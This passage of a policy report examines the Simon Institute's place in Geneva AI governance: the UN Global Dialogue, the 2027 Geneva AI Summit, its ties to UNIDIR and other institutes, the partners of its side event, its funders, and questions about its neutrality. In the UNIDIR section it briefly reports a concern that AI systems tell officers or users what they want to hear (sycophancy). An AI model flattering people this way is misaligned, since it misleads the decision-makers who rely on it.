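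Stauffer also described the Dialogue as a forum for negotiating universal norms, which goes well beyond the purpose governments gave it. In the same interview, Stauffer called for a global regime to verify that developers follow safety protocols, and said that no reliable system for this exists. Such a regime would need inspectors, access to companies and consequences for those that refuse, and the Dialogue can at most encourage governments to support creating one.

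Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) defends the Dialogue on more modest grounds, as a "Dialogue of Dialogues" that would connect the many existing AI initiatives and help them work together without a supranational regulator. The London policy institute compares this to the IPCC, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO). The IPCC is a fair comparison, but the other two are less apt because ICAO sets safety standards that its members must apply or formally opt out of, and WHO members have accepted binding rules on reporting outbreaks.

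According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Dialogue covered a wider range of issues, including long-standing civil society concerns such as the concentration of power in a few technology companies. The Panel, in its report, and participants in the Geneva discussions also acknowledged that AI's abilities are improving faster than the methods for managing its risks. A shared view of the problem has some value even without a vote, because governments that dispute the facts will not get as far as negotiating rules.

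On 23 July, Brookings held its own discussion of the summer's meetings, under a rule that kept the speakers anonymous. Several were optimistic, and more than one called the Dialogue the first real chance for governments in the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance. Others found the talks abstract and the path ahead unclear, with the UN's leadership about to change and its largest members at odds. One suggested that the UN could coordinate existing institutions. A week before the Dialogue, Komaitis (2026) had complained in *The Three Temptations Facing the UN's First Global AI Dialogue in Geneva* that too few people were asking about the geopolitical circumstances in which it would take place.

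The geopolitical worry seems to be the more serious one. The main AI powers could use a forum with no binding power to prepare an agreement if they wanted one, and even voting rights would not let a forum force the United States or China to accept limits. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. Tanner and colleagues report that no Western country joined. The Dialogue still has the advantage that both the United States and China took part, though the American delegation was at working level. But the General Assembly has so far mandated only one more session of the Dialogue, while the Panel's mandate runs for three years.

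### Plans for 2027

That second session will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments could use the review to extend the Dialogue or give it more to do. SI already trains missions in New York, so it is well placed to contribute, but any plans it has for the session do not appear to be public.

Switzerland will host a separate meeting, the Geneva AI Summit, at Palexpo on 21 and 22 June 2027. It follows summits in Britain, South Korea, France and India, a series that governments began outside the UN. The theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) by BAKOM, the Swiss communications office. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran the physics laboratory CERN until 2025, will help shape the summit as the government's delegate. ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)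 reports that the government plans to spend nearly 6 million francs on organising it. The ITU's AI for Good will run alongside the summit, according to SSRC's events listing, *Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for communications, announced the date at the Global Dialogue. His stated aims, as reported in La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), include a role for developing countries and better links between rule-making, science and practical uses of AI. These aims are close to the theme of SI's side event that day, but they are also common at the UN.

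According to the ICT4Peace Foundation (2026), the Swiss government invited it to host the summit's launch event in Zurich on 1 April 2026. The foundation and its co-host collected ideas from a roundtable there and from 55 written submissions in *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026). None of the 42 people listed at the roundtable came from SI. One of those listed was Katharina Frey, who is probably the Nina Frey due to speak with Chen in July.

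Contributors wanted the summit to produce practical tools, such as audit templates and open AI models, instead of another declaration. They agreed most on trusted infrastructure, governance tools, AI literacy, human rights, and help for smaller states. Frontier AI safety was not a separate priority, and some wanted less talk of risk. Some also flagged how much philanthropic and lobbying money in AI policy comes from "specific ideological movements". The report doesn't name these movements, but effective altruism, which SI came from, is probably one of them. However, the contributors came largely from Swiss companies and universities, and the government has since made "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" one of the summit's two priorities, so the summit could still cover SI's subject.

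A search found no public record of any SI role in the summit. There is still time for one, because BAKOM is inviting governments, businesses, researchers and civil society to join Road to Geneva, a series of preparatory events. Trust Valley, a digital security network around Lake Geneva, held one of these events in Lausanne in September, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

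## UNIDIR, other Geneva institutes and AI safety organisations: SI's links by 2026

SI's links with other institutes and AI safety organisations consist of shared staff, joint events and money. A grant is usually the best evidence of a link, because the funder decided SI was worth funding and often publishes the amount. A joint event shows only that two organisations were willing to appear together once. People who change jobs bring knowledge and contacts with them, but this doesn't require any agreement from their old employer.

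### UNIDIR's work on military AI

UNIDIR, founded in 1980, is a think tank inside the UN but independent of its Secretariat. Its researcher Yasmin Afina said at a session covered in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* (2025) that UNIDIR's job is to provide evidence for governments' disarmament talks. In March 2024, UNIDIR and Microsoft founded the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics. Afina said that the roundtable's experts come from countries including China, Russia, the United States, Kenya and Ecuador, and that UNIDIR wants to start conversations where none are taking place.

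The roundtable's main event was the Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics 2025. Nearly 500 people attended over two days, according to UNIDIR, and more than 50 experts discussed subjects such as military uses of AI, cybersecurity and international law. UNIDIR also writes briefing notes for governments and has drafted guidelines for national strategies on AI in defence. SI does similar work for diplomats who deal with civilian AI.

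Governments kept military AI out of the Scientific Panel's mandate, so formal UN talks rarely cover the two institutes' subjects together, but the technology overlaps much more. At Afina's session, Bagus Jatmiko, an Indonesian navy commander, warned that an AI system may tell officers what they want to hear, and that officers under pressure may accept it. AI safety researchers study the same tendency in ordinary chatbots, where they call telling users what they want to hear sycophancy.

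Misuse is another shared concern. In October 2025 UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, joined the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio on a panel in Paris about hostile uses of AI, including cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. UNIDIR's *What risks will artificial general intelligence and the race for tech domination* (2025) reports that Geiss himself worries most about the use of AI in weapons and military decisions, which could upset the strategic balance between states.

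We found no public record of joint work between SI and UNIDIR. That is weak evidence that they haven't worked together, because UNIDIR's account of a conference with hundreds of participants names only Microsoft as a partner.

### Renata Dwan

The clearest link between the two institutes is Renata Dwan, who directed UNIDIR from 2018 to 2020 and developed programmes there on arms control and emerging technologies, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Renata Dwan*. Dwan was later deputy director of Chatham House, then special adviser to the UN Secretary-General's technology envoy. In that post Dwan led support for the drafting of the Global Digital Compact, according to Doha Forum's *Dr. Renata Dwan*.

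In July 2026 I-AIIG described Dwan as director of tech diplomacy at SI. No starting date was found. The Doha Forum profile still places Dwan at the UN after governments adopted the Compact in September 2024, so Dwan probably moved to SI between then and July 2026.

Dwan left UNIDIR before SI existed, so Dwan's time there is little evidence of relations between the two. Dwan's work on the Compact probably matters more to SI. Dwan was on the UN's side while SI was commenting on the drafts, and would know how officials and ambassadors turn outside proposals into text. It is not clear whether Dwan dealt with SI's comments.

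### Other Geneva work on extreme AI risks

In an April 2022 update on its first year, the Simon Institute (SI) wrote that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a foundation that trains officials in international security, and the UN Library had invited it to run table-top exercises. SI did not say whether the GCSP exercise took place. It had found its pandemic exercise hard to run, partly because the exercise took up so much of diplomats' time and many would have needed security clearance.

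On 6 July 2026, the day of SI's side event, GCSP's director was due to speak in Geneva at the launch of a report by Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. GCSP's announcement, *The Essential Convergence* (2026), lists other speakers, including the heads of the Red Cross federation and of GESDA, a Geneva foundation that anticipates scientific advances, and an expert from Concordia AI in Beijing. It does not list anyone from SI.

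Strategic Foresight Group proposes a compact to prevent AI from enabling weapons of mass destruction and humans from irreversibly losing control of AI. Governments would agree on minimum safeguards, such as testing frontier models before release and reporting incidents within 72 hours, without creating a world regulator, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report, Calls For Global Rules* (2026).

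The group argues that the United States, China, the EU, India, Brazil and others are already moving towards the same safeguards. That may be true of their domestic policies, but a compact would also require some trust in each other's tests. The group's more original argument is that countries that build no frontier AI still control markets, energy, labour and materials that developers need, and could use this leverage to demand safeguards. The small missions that SI trains would have good reason to study this idea.

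Globethics, an ethics organisation based just outside Geneva, competes with SI more directly. It runs unofficial talks on AI safety that bring diplomats together with researchers, companies and civil society. Delegates from 12 missions, including those of South Africa, Bangladesh, Panama and China, attended a dinner at its 2025 forum, according to Globethics' *Harnessing the Power of AI* (2026).

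Participants at the Globethics forum could not agree that any one risk mattered most, and they spent much of their time on present harms such as weaker critical thinking and chatbots' effects on vulnerable people, whereas SI concentrates on the most capable systems. A diplomat could reasonably attend both organisations' events, but a small mission may have time for only one.

Globethics also helped arrange SI's side event in July 2026. A year earlier, Globethics, I-AIIG and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI had held a dinner during AI for Good on preventing catastrophic AI risks. All three took part in SI's event. SI may therefore have joined an existing group, and probably deserves less credit for assembling the partners than one might assume from the length of the list.

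### The side event's 18 partners

Two of the partners are AI safety organisations in the narrow sense. AI Safety Connect holds meetings, often alongside international summits, where officials, companies and researchers discuss AI safety. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI is a membership body that runs an annual conference. Stuart Russell, who spoke at the side event, helped found the association.

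The Chinese partners were the China Internet Governance Forum and a science diplomacy committee of the China Association for Science and Technology. The office of Kenya's technology envoy also took part, as did a world engineering federation through its training programme for Africa. The two Latin American partners were the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, in Brazil, and one of its institutes, the Colégio Brasileiro de Altos Estudos.

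The other partners were Globethics, the Global South Network on Trustworthy AI, the International AI Governance Association, two UN University networks, the universities of Geneva and Zurich, an institute at the University of Auckland, the Minderoo Foundation in Australia and the UN Foundation. The list included no AI companies.

I-AIIG does not say what each partner did or which host invited it. Some may have found speakers or contributed money, while others may only have let their names be used. I-AIIG probably invited the Chinese partners, so the list is poor evidence of SI's own connections in China.

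### Researchers and contacts abroad

SI's earliest joint events with research groups abroad were about biological and other catastrophic risks. In 2021 it designed a workshop with CSER in Cambridge for more than 30 researchers and policy specialists. SI reported that the workshop made UNDRR and the International Science Council want to learn more about global catastrophic risks. Both later worked with SI on the 2023 hazards study, so the workshop may well have led to a UN publication, though the only evidence for this link is SI's own account.

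The biosecurity team of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, asked SI for help with a visit to Geneva in November 2021. SI arranged a dinner for the team with senior diplomats during a meeting on the Biological Weapons Convention. The dinner cost SI $6,000 to $7,000, and one sympathetic grantmaker in the field said it would have been worth paying about $50,000 for. SI reported no comparable estimate from the diplomats.

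Julia Chen, who was due to speak for SI at the State of Geneva's stand in 2026, spent six years in Beijing at ByteDance, Amazon Web Services and Concordia AI. Chen also wrote an introduction to open AI models for SI that year. Chen's website lists SI among "current and former clients", along with The Future Society, another AI governance organisation, so Chen may be a consultant rather than an employee. Chen brings SI fluency in Mandarin and knowledge of Chinese AI policy. Concordia can reach Geneva without SI, however, as its place at the launch on 6 July shows.

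SI's staff also visited the San Francisco Bay Area before September 2025, on their way to Washington. According to the invitation, *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, they wanted to meet people interested in the Scientific Panel, great-power diplomacy and who funds such work. The event page records 39 attendees but does not name their employers, so it does not show a partnership with any AI company or safety organisation there.

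### Who has paid for SI

SI struggled to raise money in its first year. It asked EA Funds, a grant-making body of the effective altruism movement, for about $600,000 in six proposals and received $46,000. SI thought the main obstacle was its short track record in policy work that could backfire. It also agreed not to seek other grants above 100,000 francs until March 2022, to stay coordinated with funders who shared its values. The Swiss government's international law division agreed to give 50,000 francs for a project on existential risk, and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface agreed to give 30,000 for the pandemic exercise.

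Much larger sums followed within months, including $820,000 from the Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. This was about two-thirds of the funding listed on the EA Forum's page on SI in July 2022.

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and prosecutors accused its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of stealing billions of dollars from customers. The fund's staff resigned, writing that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants, according to Daily Nous' *Cryptocurrency Chaos Affects Academic Grants (updated)* (2022). Some researchers never received their money, and others tried to repay it before a court could order them to, according to a Reuters story that Awesome Capital republished as *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023).

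No public statement was found on whether SI received the full $820,000, kept it or returned any. In an undated reply to a critic on the EA Forum, SI wrote that it had secured about two years of funding, but it is unclear whether this included the Future Fund's money. SI continued its UN projects in 2023, after the collapse.

SI's largest known grant, *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support*, is $1,461,194 over two years from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, also lists the grant. Both funders file it under risks from advanced AI, though Open Philanthropy's description of SI mentions only global catastrophic risks in general. The grant may therefore have been another reason for SI's turn to AI in 2023, but it may also have come afterwards, since neither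 funder gives a date.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has continued to support SI with money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its evaluators estimate how useful each additional dollar would be to an applicant, and Tallinn decides how far to follow each evaluator. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a recommended $364,000 for SI, and its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $400,000.

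| Funder | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Future Fund | By July 2022 | $820,000 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | By July 2022 | Over $380,000 |
| Open Philanthropy | Not given | $1,461,194 over two years |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $364,000 recommended |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $400,000 recommended |

This list of donors may be incomplete, but SI publishes its full fundraising history, according to a more recent version of the EA Forum's page.

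Tallinn also funds organisations that advise on the same UN processes. In 2025 the evaluators recommended $311,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which advised the ITU, and $336,000 for The Future Society. SI and the Oxford researchers are therefore not fully independent sources when they give a government similar advice.

### Funding and neutrality

These grants are for general support, so SI decides how to spend them, and no evidence was found that a funder changed any of its recommendations. The grants more likely affect which organisations survive, because funders who worry about advanced AI will choose institutes that share the worry. SI would probably lose much of its income if it concluded that the danger was exaggerated. A diplomat who mainly wants computing power for a developing country has reason to bear this in mind when SI explains which AI issues are most urgent.

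Funders can also influence SI directly, as the limit it accepted on its fundraising in 2021 shows, but that condition concerned SI's growth and not what it told governments.

*Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, November 2026) argued that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. The criticism partly applies to SI because Tallinn and Moskovitz were early investors in Anthropic. But in 2023 SI asked the UN for independent audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which AI companies would probably find inconvenient. Other institutes in Geneva have similar problems. For example, UNIDIR runs its roundtable with Microsoft, which sells AI to armed forces.

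SI's own words are a bigger problem for its neutrality than its donors. The San Francisco invitation praised SI as neutral but also said that the West must "keep authoritarian AI capabilities in check" and recommended more American diplomacy alongside export controls. The passage calls SI "we", so SI probably wrote at least part of it. Mediators often explain to each side why talks are in its interest, but this passage adopts one side's aim, and a Chinese diplomat could reasonably object. I-AIIG still held an event with SI in 2026, which suggests that it had not seen the invitation or did not mind.

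In its 2022 update, SI told effective altruists that it had a rare chance to "inculcate longtermism" at the heart of international institutions. Longtermism is the view that protecting the long-term future is a moral priority, and promoting it is advocacy, even when SI does so through training.

In partial defence, SI wrote in the same update that it had to present its work differently to different audiences and should be open with all of them about doing so. It also said that it worked on risk in general, rather than on particular threats such as AI, partly to avoid looking partisan. SI gave up that protection when it narrowed its work to AI a year later, so its claim to neutrality now depends much more on telling the diplomats it trains who funds it and what it wants from the negotiations.
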